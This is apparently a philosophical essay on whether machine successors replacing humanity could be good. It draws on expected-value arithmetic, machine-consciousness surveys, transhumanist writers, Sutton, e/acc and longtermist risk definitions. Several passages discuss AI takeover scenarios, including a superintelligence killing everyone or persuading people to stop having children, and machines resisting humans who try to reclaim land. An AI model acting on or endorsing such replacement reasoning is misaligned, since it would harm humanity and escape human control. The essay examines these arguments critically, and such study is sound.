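Their reasons are partly metaphysical. Physicalists, who think that reality is fundamentally physical, have never explained how matter gives rise to experience. Bekkers and Ciaunica avoid this problem by taking experience as fundamental and treating a living body as the way a mind appears from outside. But they accept that evidence alone cannot decide between metaphysical theories. Someone could also agree that experience is fundamental but think that some minds might look like computers from outside.

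They also consider whether a machine could have feelings without being alive. They reply that such feelings would be so unlike ours that we would need another word for them, and that we could just as well attribute them to a rock with a smiley face painted on it. But if being a certain machine felt awful, that would be bad for the machine whatever we called the feeling.

Even if they are right, someone might build an artificial organism that maintained its own body. Such a successor could be conscious on their view, but it would need food or something like it, and it would be harder to copy than software. The efficiency argument for replacement would then be much weaker.

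### Telling whether a machine is conscious

Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) argue in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* that behaviour is better evidence of consciousness in aliens than in robots. If an alien behaves as though it is grieving, the best explanation may be that it is. But if engineers designed a robot to imitate the outward signs of consciousness, the design already explains the behaviour. The robot might still be conscious, but its behaviour, including its answers when we ask, gives us little reason to think so.

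A conscious machine might also deny having experiences, for example because its developers had trained it to. The median participant in Caviola and Saad's survey expected 14% of conversational AI systems to claim experiences that they did not have, and 11.5% of digital minds to deny experiences that they did have. Even these modest shares could amount to many systems, so a society could not determine which machines were conscious just by asking them.

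*Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) suggests that there may sometimes be no fact about whether an entity is conscious. We learned to use the word "consciousness" among other humans, who have bodies and share a world with us, and the concept would not apply to an entity whose behaviour was truly inscrutable. A total utilitarian therefore could not estimate the probability that such successors were conscious. She would have to decide whether to count their states as welfare. Successors who lived and talked with people would be easier to judge.

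### What the experts expected

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. Of these, 18 studied digital minds, 18 worked on AI research or policy, 20 were philosophers, cognitive scientists or other academics, and seven were professional forecasters. The other four claimed no specific expertise. The median estimates were a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that somebody will create one. For creation by a given date, the medians were 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

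They were less sure that digital minds would fare well. Caviola and Saad asked them to suppose that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to rate the welfare of all digital minds ten years later from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive). The mean was 4.4, just above neutral, and about a fifth of those who answered expected it to be negative on balance. Optimists argued that happy systems might be more productive and that digital minds might be able to alter themselves to avoid bad experiences. Pessimists argued that companies may design them to be useful and obedient rather than happy, and that training might be painful.

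The sample is probably biased, as Caviola and Saad warn, because they recruited through digital-minds research groups, academic networks and AI organisations, and most participants had ties to communities that already take digital minds seriously. The specialists in digital minds gave a median chance of 50.5% that a digital mind would exist by 2040, compared with 35% among the academics and 15% among the forecasters, though seven forecasters are too few to show much. However, a separate survey of 582 AI researchers by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues found similar results. Their median estimates were a 25% chance that AI would have subjective experience by 2034 and a 70% chance by 2100.

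None of these numbers is the probability that a particular population of successors would be conscious. A society could know that conscious machines are possible and still build machines that aren't conscious. But a total utilitarian could favor replacement even if the probability that the successors would be conscious were far below 90%.

### Why doubt alone does not stop a total utilitarian

Suppose that humanity's future is worth 1 if it continues, and that the successors' future is worth 1,000 if they are conscious and nothing otherwise. If the probability that they are conscious is *p*, immediate replacement has an expected value of 1,000 × *p*, which is greater than the value of humanity's future whenever *p* is above 0.1%. The expected value is 500 if *p* is 50%, and still 10 if *p* is only 1%.

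A defender of humanity who relied on this doubt alone would therefore have to be more than 99.9% sure that the machines were not conscious. Bekkers and Ciaunica may be that sure, but that is a lot of confidence to place in a metaphysical theory that evidence cannot settle. The doubt would matter more if the machines' future were worth only twice humanity's, because the probability that they were conscious would then have to exceed one half for replacement to have the higher expected value.

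Someone might refuse to gamble with humanity's existence at any such odds. That is reasonable, but it is inconsistent with the usual way of applying total utilitarianism to uncertain choices, which values a 1% chance of 1,000 units of welfare the same as a certain 10.

### Waiting to find out

So far the society has had to choose at once. Suppose instead that it can wait until research settles whether the machines would be conscious, and then replace humanity only if they would. Waiting costs a fraction *d* of the successors' value, because they start later. At a probability of one half, the expected values are

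replace now: ½ × 1,000 = 500

wait: ½ × 1,000 × (1 − *d*) + ½ × 1 = 500.5 − 500*d*

Waiting is better if *d* is less than 0.1%. (This leaves out the welfare of the people who live during the delay, which slightly favours waiting.) For any probability *p*, the limit is (1 − *p*) / (1,000 × *p*), which gives these results:

| Probability that the machines are conscious | Value of replacing now | Largest loss worth accepting in order to wait |
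|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900 | 0.01% |
| 50% | 500 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 100 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 10 | 9.9% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 99.9% |

Whether 0.1% is a long time depends on how long the successors would last. If they would flourish at a steady rate for a million years, and waiting simply took years off the beginning, 0.1% would be a thousand years. If they would last for ten thousand years, it would be only ten. (Delay may cost more if it also holds up the settlement of space.)

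Waiting has an advantage only because replacement is irreversible. If the machines turn out to be empty, a society that has already replaced humanity cannot get it back. Suppose instead that people could be brought back from frozen embryos after a mistake, with a tenth of humanity's value lost. Replacing now would then be worth 500.45 rather than 500, and waiting would be better only if it reduced the expected value by less than 0.01%.

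A total utilitarian might do better still by keeping a few humans in reserve. If a small population used 0.01% of the resources and could repopulate the Earth should the machines turn out not to be conscious, the expected value would again be about 500.45, without any delay. The token population that Shiller allows for the sake of diversity could also serve this purpose. But the humans would need the power to take their land back from the machines, which could resist even if they weren't conscious.

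Waiting has no benefit if it would leave the probability at one half, because the society would face the same choice later with less to gain. If research has a one-in-ten chance of settling the question, the acceptable loss falls from 0.1% to 0.01%. Partial progress may not help either. Even if evidence lowered the probability from 50% to 5%, replacement would still be worth 50, so the total utilitarian would go ahead. She has a reason to wait only if evidence could push the probability below 0.1%, and studies of how machines behave seem unlikely to provide such evidence if Schwitzgebel and Pober are right about mimicry.

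The calculation also assumes that later generations will act on what they learn. They might discover that the machines would be very happy and still refuse to be replaced, or they might die in a catastrophe first. At a probability of one half, a chance greater than about 0.1% of either outcome would cancel the benefit of waiting. A total utilitarian who took these figures literally would therefore favor replacing humanity now, unless she were very confident that later generations would survive and act on what they learned.

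### Machines that suffer

The worst outcome considered so far is a world of machines that feel nothing. Suppose the probability of consciousness is still one half, but conscious machines have an 80% chance of a future worth 1,000 and a 20% chance of one worth −1,000. Replacing humanity at once has an expected value of 400 − 100 = 300, so the total utilitarian still prefers it to letting humanity continue.

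Waiting, however, becomes much more attractive, because replacing humanity with miserable machines would add a future worth −1,000 in these figures, while replacing it with empty ones would only lose a future worth 1. If research could reveal in advance how the machines would fare, waiting would be worth 400.6 before subtracting any loss from delay. It would be better than immediate replacement even if the delay lost a quarter of the successors' value.

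All of this assumes that happiness in some lives can make up for misery in others. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) shows how plausible principles lead to a different view, on which some lives are so terrible that no number of happy lives could make up for adding even one. One main premise is that ten billion lives of unrelieved agony would be worse than any number of lives that are not quite worth living. The other is that enough of these slightly bad lives could outweigh any number of happy ones.

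Suppose that one tortured life were no worse than a thousand slightly bad lives. Then two would be no worse than two thousand, and ten billion would be no worse than ten trillion, which contradicts the premise about agony. So one tortured life must be worse than any number of slightly bad lives. Now take a trillion happy machines. Some number of slightly bad lives would outweigh them, and one tortured machine is worse than that many slightly bad lives. The tortured machine therefore outweighs the trillion happy ones. (This reasoning also assumes that we can rank any two populations, that the ranking is transitive, and that it does not depend on lives that are the same in both.)

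Mogensen doesn't endorse the conclusion, which seems to make the extinction of all sentient life desirable, but he finds that every way of avoiding it has a drawback. Denying that every pair of populations can be ranked hardly helps, because ten billion tortured lives could still outweigh any amount of happiness, and far more people than that may live in the future. Total utilitarians reject the premise about agony, so they must say that ten billion tortured lives would be better than some vast number of slightly bad ones. The remaining option is to hold that some lives are so good that adding them makes up for any number of slightly bad lives. Machines with exceptionally meaningful lives would be obvious candidates, so this option could favour replacement.

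In Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a joyful city's happiness depends on the misery of one child, and a few citizens who learn about her walk away. Some people think the story directly supports the conclusion, but Mogensen thinks we sympathise with those who leave because the city wrongs the child, not because her suffering outweighs everyone's happiness. When he imagines that she lives in a distant country and that the city's happiness does not depend on her misery, he no longer has the same reaction. A world of machines could resemble either version, but it would be closer to Le Guin's if producing happy machines required others to suffer in training.

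Mogensen's conclusion, if true, does little to help defenders of humanity. Some future humans will almost certainly have terrible lives, whereas machines without experiences would never suffer, so the conclusion implies that a world of such machines would be a better outcome than humanity's survival. Doubt about whether the machines were conscious would then no longer count against replacement. Mogensen points out that we may still have reasons to conserve humanity that do not depend on ranking populations, such as those Frick describes.

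Replacing humanity with conscious machines, however, could make the future worse on this view, because there could be so many of these machines. As long as happy lives never make an outcome worse, the view implies that the future with fewer tortured lives is better. If another 100 billion humans live and one in a million has a tortured life, there will be 100,000 such lives. If a million billion machines live and only one in a billion has a tortured life, there will be a million. Humanity's future would then be better, even though each machine would be a thousand times less likely than a human to have a tortured life.

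## How transhumanists have answered

Most of the arguments so far treat humans and their successors as two populations, one of which replaces the other. Transhumanists, who hope technology will take people far beyond their present limits, often disagree, because they think our successors could be ourselves, much altered. But people also use the word "transhumanist" for writers who welcome machines as heirs and don't mind whether any humans survive. Some well-known figures have held both positions, occasionally in the same essay.

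### Enhancing the people who already exist

*Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2003) calls human nature a half-baked beginning that we can learn to remould. We live for seven or eight decades, forget everyday things, and owe much of our happiness or unhappiness to an inherited temperament. Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being with vastly greater capacities than any present human. Chimpanzees cannot understand our philosophies or ambitions, and he suspects that we are just as unable to understand much of what would be valuable in a posthuman life. *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) adds that it could be very good for human beings to become posthuman. The benefit would then go to people who already exist.

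He denies that this means favouring posthumans over humans. He borrows the philosopher David Lewis's view that you value something only if you would want to desire it, and always if you would, once you knew it perfectly and thought about it as clearly as you could. Some posthuman goods may already meet that condition, so pursuing them would serve our own ideals. But if the comparison with chimpanzees is right, nobody could know these goods perfectly without first becoming posthuman, and the change might alter what they want. Someone who joins a cult may come to want its way of life, but that doesn't show they valued it all along. Lewis's condition about clear thinking probably excludes the cult, but it is harder to say whether it excludes a process that rebuilds the mind doing the thinking.

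Bostrom rejects one kind of replacement. He imagines someone painlessly killing the six billion people then alive and replacing them with six billion very similar people. He says we should strongly resist this because six billion people would die against their will, and "Human beings are not disposable." For similar reasons, he wants as many living people as possible to have the chance to become posthuman, and thinks replacing them with new posthumans would be worse.

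However, Bostrom also says that we may favour future people being posthuman if their lives would be more worthwhile than human lives, whether or not we could become posthuman ourselves. So his objection to killing covers everyone now alive but doesn't require humanity to continue. Nothing in his essay clearly counts against a generation freely choosing to have posthuman successors instead of human children, as Shiller proposes. Bostrom's reason for favouring posthumans is mostly welfare, in a broad sense that includes knowledge, art and character.

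Three features of his view might still separate transformation from replacement, and one is choice. In *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, Bostrom (2005) describes transhumanists as wanting individuals to have broad discretion over which technologies they use on themselves, and parents normally to have the right to choose enhancements for their future children. Many people might decline enhancement. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1994) reports that when he described much longer lives to several audiences, at least three quarters of the listeners seemed to feel that human lives were already too long.

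Bostrom also thinks that careful, gradual change may be the only way for people to learn which parts of themselves they would be willing to give up. Education can transform someone's mind without ending her existence, and he thinks adding capacities threatens her identity less than removing them, as brain damage does. She probably survives the change if she keeps her most important memories, activities and feelings.

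The philosopher Allen Porter suspects that transhumanists claim continuity with older traditions partly to reassure people who worry about a break between humans and posthumans. He may well be right, but the continuity could still be real.

### A population that uploads its minds

The Guardian's *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner party where the host congratulated his guests, who all worked in AI. One guest recalled him saying they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically, because people could upload their consciousness instead. Nobody can yet upload a mind, which Bostrom describes as copying the detailed computational processes of a particular brain onto a computer.

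Suppose that all 100 members of the invented society choose to upload, and that the procedure destroys their brains. If a person exists wherever her memories and character do, nobody has died, and the society now has 100 digital members, who can make back-up copies of themselves and travel at the speed of light. But if a person is a living organism, all 100 members have died, and machines that remember being them have replaced them. Asking the machines would not show which view is right, because on either view each would remember deciding to upload and then waking up.

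The consent of the 100 does not settle the question either. They agreed to something they believed they would survive. If they were wrong, their consent was based on a mistake, like that of a patient who agrees to an operation because her surgeon wrongly told her it was safe.

The case is harder if the scan leaves the brain intact, so that Maria wakes up in a hospital bed and her upload wakes up in the computer beside it. If a technician then killed Maria on the ground that she was safely in the computer, she would have good reason to object. But the destructive procedure differs mainly in when the brain dies. A believer in uploading could plausibly reply that both are continuations of the earlier Maria, and that she loses less if only one of them survives than if neither does, though this would be little comfort to the Maria in the bed.

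The roboticist Hans Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, suggests that one copy of a person could remain on Earth, with a mind altered to prefer staying, while a bolder copy emigrates into space. He also thinks it will probably be possible to preserve a person while replacing every part of her body and brain with something better. Minsky expects the same, and says that in doing so "we'll be making ourselves into machines".

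Replacing a brain bit by bit avoids the problem of two Marias, because there is only ever one. It also seems to let her stop if something goes wrong. But the most serious danger might be impossible to notice. If the artificial parts reproduced her behaviour without supporting consciousness, she would go on saying that she felt fine. Bostrom's advice to proceed by small steps works well for a drug that might dull her sense of humour, since her friends would notice, but not for a replacement that might end her consciousness.

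Individual choice offers a better safeguard, because some people would probably refuse to upload. If 90 members of the society uploaded and it turned out that uploading kills, those 90 would be dead, but humanity would survive through the ten who refused. Even if uploading does preserve people, a society in which everyone uploads has ended the biological species. Someone who cares only about existing people would see no loss in that, but someone who values humanity for its own sake would have to decide whether the uploads are still part of it.

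### A little change in every generation

The appeal to personal continuity fails when the change happens between parents and children, because a child is a different person from her parents, however alike they are. Suppose each generation keeps 95% of its parents' distinctively human traits. Less than half of the original traits would remain after 14 generations (about 350 years), and less than a tenth after 45 generations (about 1,100 years). The first generation would find the last very strange, even though every parent could recognise her own children.

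A neighbouring society might instead build the same strange beings at once and stop having children. The two societies would end up in the same place, so any moral difference must lie in how they got there. The slow route has the clear advantage that no generation is the last, so nobody has to live knowing that their kind of life ends with them. Parents also raise their successors and pass on what they care about, and any generation could decide that the changes had gone far enough.

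That last advantage depends on people being free to stop. If enhanced children get the best jobs, a couple who would prefer an ordinary child have a strong reason to enhance their child anyway. Every couple might choose enhancement for this reason, even if they would all prefer that nobody did. Bostrom accepts that a society may restrict choices that substantially affect other people, so he could support limits on enhancement. But he also wants everyone to have access to it as soon as possible, which would make the pressure to enhance harder to escape.

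Even if nobody enhanced anyone, natural evolution would eventually produce descendants who were not human. Minsky says we have tended to see ourselves as the final product of evolution, although our evolution has not stopped. Someone who objects to any future without humans would therefore have to object to natural evolution too. She could do so consistently by hoping that people will one day stop their species from evolving further. A less demanding view is that gradual change is acceptable if each generation keeps what matters, so what changes is more important than how quickly it changes.

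### Mind children

Moravec went much further than defending enhancement, predicting in *Mind Children* (1988) that cultural change would sweep the human race away, "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Living things once passed on nearly all their information in genes, whereas people now keep more and more of it in libraries and computers. Culture still depends on humans to maintain it, but Moravec argued that once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, it will evolve without us, and our DNA will have lost an evolutionary race.

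Moravec's 1994 talk describes the transition in more detail, and humans do rather well at first. Taxes on fully automated companies fund a pension for everyone from birth. Robots have no vote, but their makers design them to enjoy serving. People may perfect their bodies within broad human limits, but anyone who wants to go beyond these must give up legal standing as a human, take a severance payment and leave Earth. Moravec calls these emigrants "Exes", a name he also gives to company divisions in space whose parent firms have failed.

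This starts as a way to share the solar system, but he doesn't expect the arrangement to protect humans for ever. Among the Exes, others will probably eat any being that fails to keep up, to use its matter and energy. He says the same may routinely happen to humans who wait too long on Earth. Whether humanity will then have produced a worthy successor or transformed itself depends, he says, on one's point of view. The humans who are eaten, though, will presumably have been replaced rather than transformed.

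Moravec bases his answer on evolution. Natural selection explains which beings survive, but the survivors need not be better in any other way, and he expects parasites to evolve among the Exes. He also expects decency to survive, because long-lived beings need good reputations to trade with one another. This gives some reason to hope that the Exes would treat one another well, but less reason to hope that they would treat humans on Earth well, since humans would have little to trade.

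According to Elon University's record of his predictions, Moravec thought that we should both change ourselves and build robot children, because evolution had fitted us for villages of up to 200 people and we now live in cities of millions. This mismatch is a reason to change people, cities or both, but a weaker reason to build robots, which would be well suited to modern life but would not make it easier for us.

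Minsky took up Moravec's phrase and saw little sense in dividing the future into "us" and "them". He answers the question in his title, whether robots will inherit the Earth, with "Yes, but they will be our children." Much of his case is about intelligence. Experiments suggested to him that people can learn and retain only about two bits of information a second. At that rate, someone learning for twelve hours a day would retain about three billion bits in a century, less than a compact disc holds. Artificial minds might think a million times faster, so half a minute would seem as long to them as a year does to us.

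Greater intelligence could be very good for whoever has it. It is less clear why we should want more of it in the world if nobody now alive benefits and humans disappear. Minsky answers that we owe our minds to all the creatures that ever lived and died in the struggle of evolution, and that their work must not end in waste. But those creatures were not working towards anything, and they can't be disappointed. Whether what they left is wasted depends on whether the resulting future is worth having, and the appeal to their struggles doesn't show whether it is.

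### Leaving because we are bad

The philosopher Eric Dietrich, in *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007), gives a moral argument for human extinction. He argues that humans are causing a mass extinction of other species, and that they rape, murder and abuse one another. He traces some of their worst behaviour to evolution, and so doubts that education can cure it. He concludes that if we could build machines with the better parts of our nature, morally we should, "and then we should exit, stage left". The machines would continue our art and science and leave the rest of life on Earth in peace.

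Dietrich considers the objection that his machines would know too much to feel awe. They would inherit a scientific view of the world without ever having believed that thunder was a god, so they would lack the wonder that inspires art and discovery. He replies that philosophical problems would give them that wonder. Scientists have moved on from Aristotle's physics, but philosophers still debate his arguments, and machines would find consciousness and free will as baffling as we do.

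His reason mainly concerns wrongdoing. He also wants less suffering for humans and animals, but he doesn't argue that machines would be happier or more numerous than we are. His evidence is open to dispute, particularly his claim that rape has an evolutionary origin, and evolved tendencies need not always have the same effects. Homicide rates differ more than tenfold between countries whose people share the same evolved psychology, which suggests that laws and customs can greatly affect how people behave.

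Bostrom starts from much the same facts but concludes that we may legitimately reform ourselves. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* counts murder, rape, genocide and torture among the products of our own nature. If Dietrich's engineers understood the human mind well enough to leave cruelty out of a copy, they might also be able to reduce it in humans. Reform would probably be harder than starting over, but the people who have done no serious wrong, including every newborn child, have a reasonable claim that humanity should try it before giving up.

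### Succession as something that will happen anyway

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning, in which machines learn from rewards, thinks that humans will hand over to digital intelligence or to augmented humans. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gives four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view about how to run the world.
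2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Patel accepts all four steps, but the argument is weaker than it looks. Countries can agree to restrict a technology without a world government, as they did with chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The last step is doubtful as stated, because the cleverest people rarely rule. The argument also concerns power more than survival. Humans could lose control of the world and keep living in it, which would be succession in Sutton's sense but not replacement.

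Being inevitable would not make replacement good. Everyone will die, but that is no reason to welcome anyone's death or bring it forward. Sutton (2026), in the Los Angeles talk *The future of AI*, said that AI might be "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and concluded that, if so, people should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Courage may be a sensible attitude to something people cannot prevent, but to take pride in it they would also need a reason to think the outcome is good.

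Sutton does offer other reasons. He told Patel that, from the universe's point of view, we are moving from an age in which living things copy themselves without understanding how they work to an age of design. Bernard Williams would have answered that the universe has no point of view. Sutton also thinks that the world is in a pretty bad state, which makes him open to change, and that humans should not feel entitled to the future just because they were here first. Patel replied that the kind of change matters, since the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes.

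Sutton said it is "our choice" whether to regard AI systems as our offspring. Patel pointed out that kinship would not be enough to justify handing them power, since we would hesitate to hand power to the next generation of humans if we learned they would be Nazis. He would prefer to give AI good values, as parents try to do with children. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to give, but agreed that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". That is hard to reconcile with the idea that succession is inevitable, because if it will happen whatever people choose, it isn't voluntary for those who refuse.

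Sutton sometimes describes goals other than replacing humanity. Amii's *Richard Sutton’s AI Week Keynote* (2022) reports that he wants people to understand intelligence well enough to create beings of greater intelligence or to become them. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that he argued in another talk that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. If machines have interests, this is a good objection to Moravec's contented servants, but refusing to enslave machines doesn't require making them our successors.

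In *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, a podcast episode with Sutton as the guest, Daniel Faggella asks what should come after humanity and how we should define and create "a worthy successor". He values something closer to capability than to happiness, which he calls "potentia", roughly the range of powers that life can develop. He thinks human love and happiness are minor compared with what is possible. Requiring the successor to be worthy at least rules out handing the world to whichever machine comes first.

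It is hard to say what makes a successor worthy. Critics point out that many impressive-sounding standards give absurd results at the extreme. By one common measure, for example, random noise is as complex as anything can be. Faggella need not define potentia as complexity, but he must explain why more potentia would be better if nobody enjoyed it. Sympathetic readers think he is asking which processes should shape the future, without assuming that machines must replace us.

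Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement to speed up technological progress, including progress in AI. Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, quotes a statement of its principles by a writer who calls himself Beff Jezos. Jezos claims that the universe tends towards futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy, and that the movement should help this happen. His argument appeals to both evolution and inevitability. But a physical tendency doesn't need our help and gives us no reason to help. The principle itself also doesn't require the end of humanity, since humans capture a good deal of energy too.

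### Why people find succession appealing

Kulveit thinks successionism spreads because it relieves a painful conflict. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but also want to think of themselves as good. They may dread extinction, feel sad that machines could make human achievements obsolete, and want to be on the winning side of history. If they believe AI is humanity's rightful heir, they can see themselves as heroes and the future as bright. People can build this belief from existing ideas, including guilt about human cruelty, opposition to speciesism, the image of AI as our children, and the claim that nobody can stop progress.

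Kulveit recognises that this could explain the belief whether or not the belief is true. He says he considers successionism false and dangerous, but he deliberately leaves out most of the argument for that. A commenter on the essay complained that it is bad form to explain opponents' beliefs psychologically before answering their arguments, and that someone could write a very similar essay about people who worry about AI safety. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat overlapping concerns about beliefs in AI doom.

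This kind of explanation still has some use, because if AI developers would find successionism comforting whether or not it were true, the fact that some of them believe it is little evidence for it. But whether Shiller's argument is sound doesn't depend on who finds it comforting. The explanation also fits Dietrich less well, since he was writing in 2007, when human-level machines seemed far away, and was complaining about what humans do to one another and to other species.

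In an appendix, Kulveit argues directly against replacing humanity. He says that most people want their children to inherit the future, so anyone who set out to replace humanity would probably need force or trickery. This is a strong objection to most realistic ways of doing it, though not to an extinction that everyone freely chose. He also says that extinction would betray the countless generations who struggled and sacrificed to get us here. Minsky appealed to much the same history in favour of intelligent machines, so appealing to it is not enough to show which of them is right.

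Kulveit's most useful suggestion is that humans are far from the limits of how wise they could become, individually and together, and should improve themselves before deciding whether to hand over to anything. Bostrom wanted something similar in 2003, but more urgently. He wrote that about 150,000 people die every day without having had the chance to become posthuman. Those deaths are a reason to extend lives quickly, provided that the haste doesn't risk killing everyone, but they are no reason to build successors, because successors would not save any of the people dying.

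## How longtermists have answered

Bostrom wanted quick progress for the sake of the people who die each day without having become posthuman. But *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), published the same year, gave utilitarians a reason to put safety first. It starts from the fact that the stars are already burning fuel that an advanced civilisation could use to support happy lives. Longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a central moral priority, often cite the argument to show how much would be lost if humanity died out. It is less clear what would be lost if machines used the stars instead.

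### Why a utilitarian should not hurry

Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. With technology that engineers have so far only outlined, each star could power 10⁴² computer operations a second, and he estimates that a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁷. Each star could therefore support 10²⁵ minds, or 10³⁸ across the supercluster. If each mind lives for a century, a century's delay in settling space loses 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ every second. For readers who doubt that digital minds are possible, Bostrom also calculates that if each star supported ten billion ordinary humans, a second's delay would still lose more than ten trillion lives.

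Bostrom says that a standard utilitarian can reduce her whole duty to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!", even though these numbers seem to give a total utilitarian reason to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years. If a civilisation could flourish for one billion, a ten-year delay would take away only a hundred-millionth of its future, whereas a disaster that kept it from ever leaving Earth would take away nearly all of it. Lowering the chance of such a disaster by one percentage point is therefore worth one percent of a billion years, or ten million years of delay.

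A utilitarian with a person-affecting view has a harder choice. If nobody alive today will see space settled, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each living person, which Bostrom considers comparable to the harm of poverty and disease. If some people alive today might see it, they could gain enormously, but only if the technology arrives before they die. The utilitarian then has to balance safety against speed, as in Bostrom's later work on when to launch superintelligence.

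According to the Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry on the term, writers now mostly use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss if space settlement failed or went badly, rather than the loss from delaying it. This newer sense is also the one that matters for replacement.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Bostrom defined an existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002) as one where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition doesn't mention humans.

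Suppose that machines kill everyone painlessly and then fill the galaxy with happy, curious minds. If an existential catastrophe is defined as the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the curtailment of its potential, this might not be one. The machines are intelligent and come from Earth, so if they count as alive, Earth-originating intelligent life has survived. Its potential is also intact, if that consists of the welfare, knowledge and art it could produce. But if humans lived for a billion years under a tyranny that never let them leave Earth, that would be an existential catastrophe by the same definition, even though humanity had survived.

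Some longtermists use the word "human" just as broadly. Torres quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who in their case for strong longtermism apply it to *Homo sapiens* and to any descendants with at least comparable moral status, "even if they are non-biological". By this definition, machines that counted as our descendants could kill all of us without causing human extinction. Torres says this would be more like genocide than omnicide, the murder of everyone. Two people might therefore agree that we must prevent human extinction even though one wants to preserve our species and the other would be content for such descendants to replace it.

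People can use these definitions without wanting humanity to end. Those who write about the next million years can't assume that our descendants will still belong to our species, so they need a broad term. Bostrom also warns that a disaster can be unacceptable even if it falls outside his definition, such as a world war from which humanity could recover. As the last section described, he thinks we should strongly resist anyone who would kill everybody and replace them with similar people.

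Still, the definitions make it easy to misread longtermists' claims about risk. Torres reports that the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at about one in ten over the next century. Because human extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe, this figure is not an estimate of the chance that humans will die out. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom led in Oxford, sometimes used a separate term, "hx-risk", for threats to humans in particular, according to AI Frontiers.

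### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, much as we distinguish dying from being dead. Of the three groups described earlier, equivalence theorists object to extinction only if the process is bad, further-loss theorists also object to the state itself, and pro-extinctionists would welcome it.

Torres applies the three positions to a superintelligence that ends humanity in different ways. In one case it kills everyone within a week. In another it persuades people that having children is wrong, and humanity dies out over 120 years. An equivalence theorist would condemn the killing but not the persuasion, provided the arguments were good and nobody was coerced. A further-loss theorist would consider both terrible. Most pro-extinctionists would welcome the persuasion and condemn the killing, while thinking the world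 had improved once the killing was over.

Torres mostly assumes that the superintelligence has no moral value of its own. If it instead left behind machines with good lives, an equivalence theorist would reach the same verdict, because she considers only what happened to the people. Torres holds a qualified version of this position and argues that it gives us strong reasons to prevent any catastrophe that would kill everyone.

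A further-loss theorist's verdict would depend on what she thinks we would lose. Ord argues that humans may be the only beings in the universe who can act for moral reasons, but machines might be able to do that too. The philosopher Günther Anders feared that extinction would be a second death for the dead, since nobody would remember them, though machines with good archives could remember them better than we do.

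Pro-extinctionists would disagree about replacing humanity with machines. Those who want humans gone because of the harm we do to other species could accept machines that left those species alone. But anyone who agreed with Schopenhauer that existence is mostly suffering would see a galaxy full of sentient machines as the same misfortune on a larger scale.

Longtermists usually put most weight on the welfare that would be lost if humanity went extinct. In a 2013 essay that Torres quotes, Peter Singer, Nick Beckstead and Matthew Wage wrote that the worst thing about human extinction would be that there would be no future generations. A longtermist who agrees has to explain why generations of machines would not be an adequate replacement.

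### If machines would settle space anyway

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that many longtermists have not explained this. He describes the usual case for delaying advanced AI as combining Bostrom's argument that even a small reduction in existential risk is worth a long delay with the claim that delay would give researchers time to make AI safer. Barnett objects that Bostrom's argument fits an asteroid much better than AI. A large enough asteroid would leave no civilisation behind, but machines that had taken over could settle the galaxy. He thinks treating the two disasters alike requires a preference for the human species as such, which utilitarians have traditionally rejected.

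He thinks the death of everyone now alive would be a disaster. He also accepts that a utilitarian could consistently favour delay because she expects the machines to be unconscious, to suffer or to care less about welfare than humans do. But he complains that longtermists rarely give evidence for these expectations.

If the concern is for people now alive, Barnett replies that delay would harm them too. About 68 million people would die in each year of a pause, and he assumes that advanced AI could have saved them. If a ten-year pause reduced the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%, it would remove a 1% risk to everyone but lead to 680 million deaths, or about 8.3% of the world's population. On these assumptions, a pause benefits existing people only if each year of it lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. One of his critics expects a pause to lower the risk by more than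 that. The assumption that AI would quickly end death from age and disease is also very optimistic, and if medicine improved more slowly, a pause would cause far fewer deaths.

Barnett doubts that most people care much about the species. He imagines a choice between two futures. In one, everyone now alive enjoys a century of utopia and then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens take over the world. In the other, everyone has two hellish years and a painful death, and a new set of humans takes their place. He expects most people to choose the first. They probably would, but mainly to avoid the two years of hell. A better test would give the living the same happy century in both futures and change only who came afterwards.

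### What an arbitrary AI would do with the stars

The most important reply to Barnett is that machines might settle the galaxy without producing much of value there. Let *r* be the value of the machines' future divided by the value of humanity's. An asteroid would lose all of humanity's future, while a machine takeover would lose a fraction 1 − *r* of it. If the future lasts a billion years, the delay worth accepting to lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point is ten million years multiplied by 1 − *r*:

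| Value of *r* | What a takeover loses | Delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All of humanity's future | 10 million years |
| 0.9 | A tenth of it | 1 million years |
| 0.99 | A hundredth of it | 100,000 years |
| 1 | Nothing | None |
| 2 | Nothing, and the future is worth twice as much | None |

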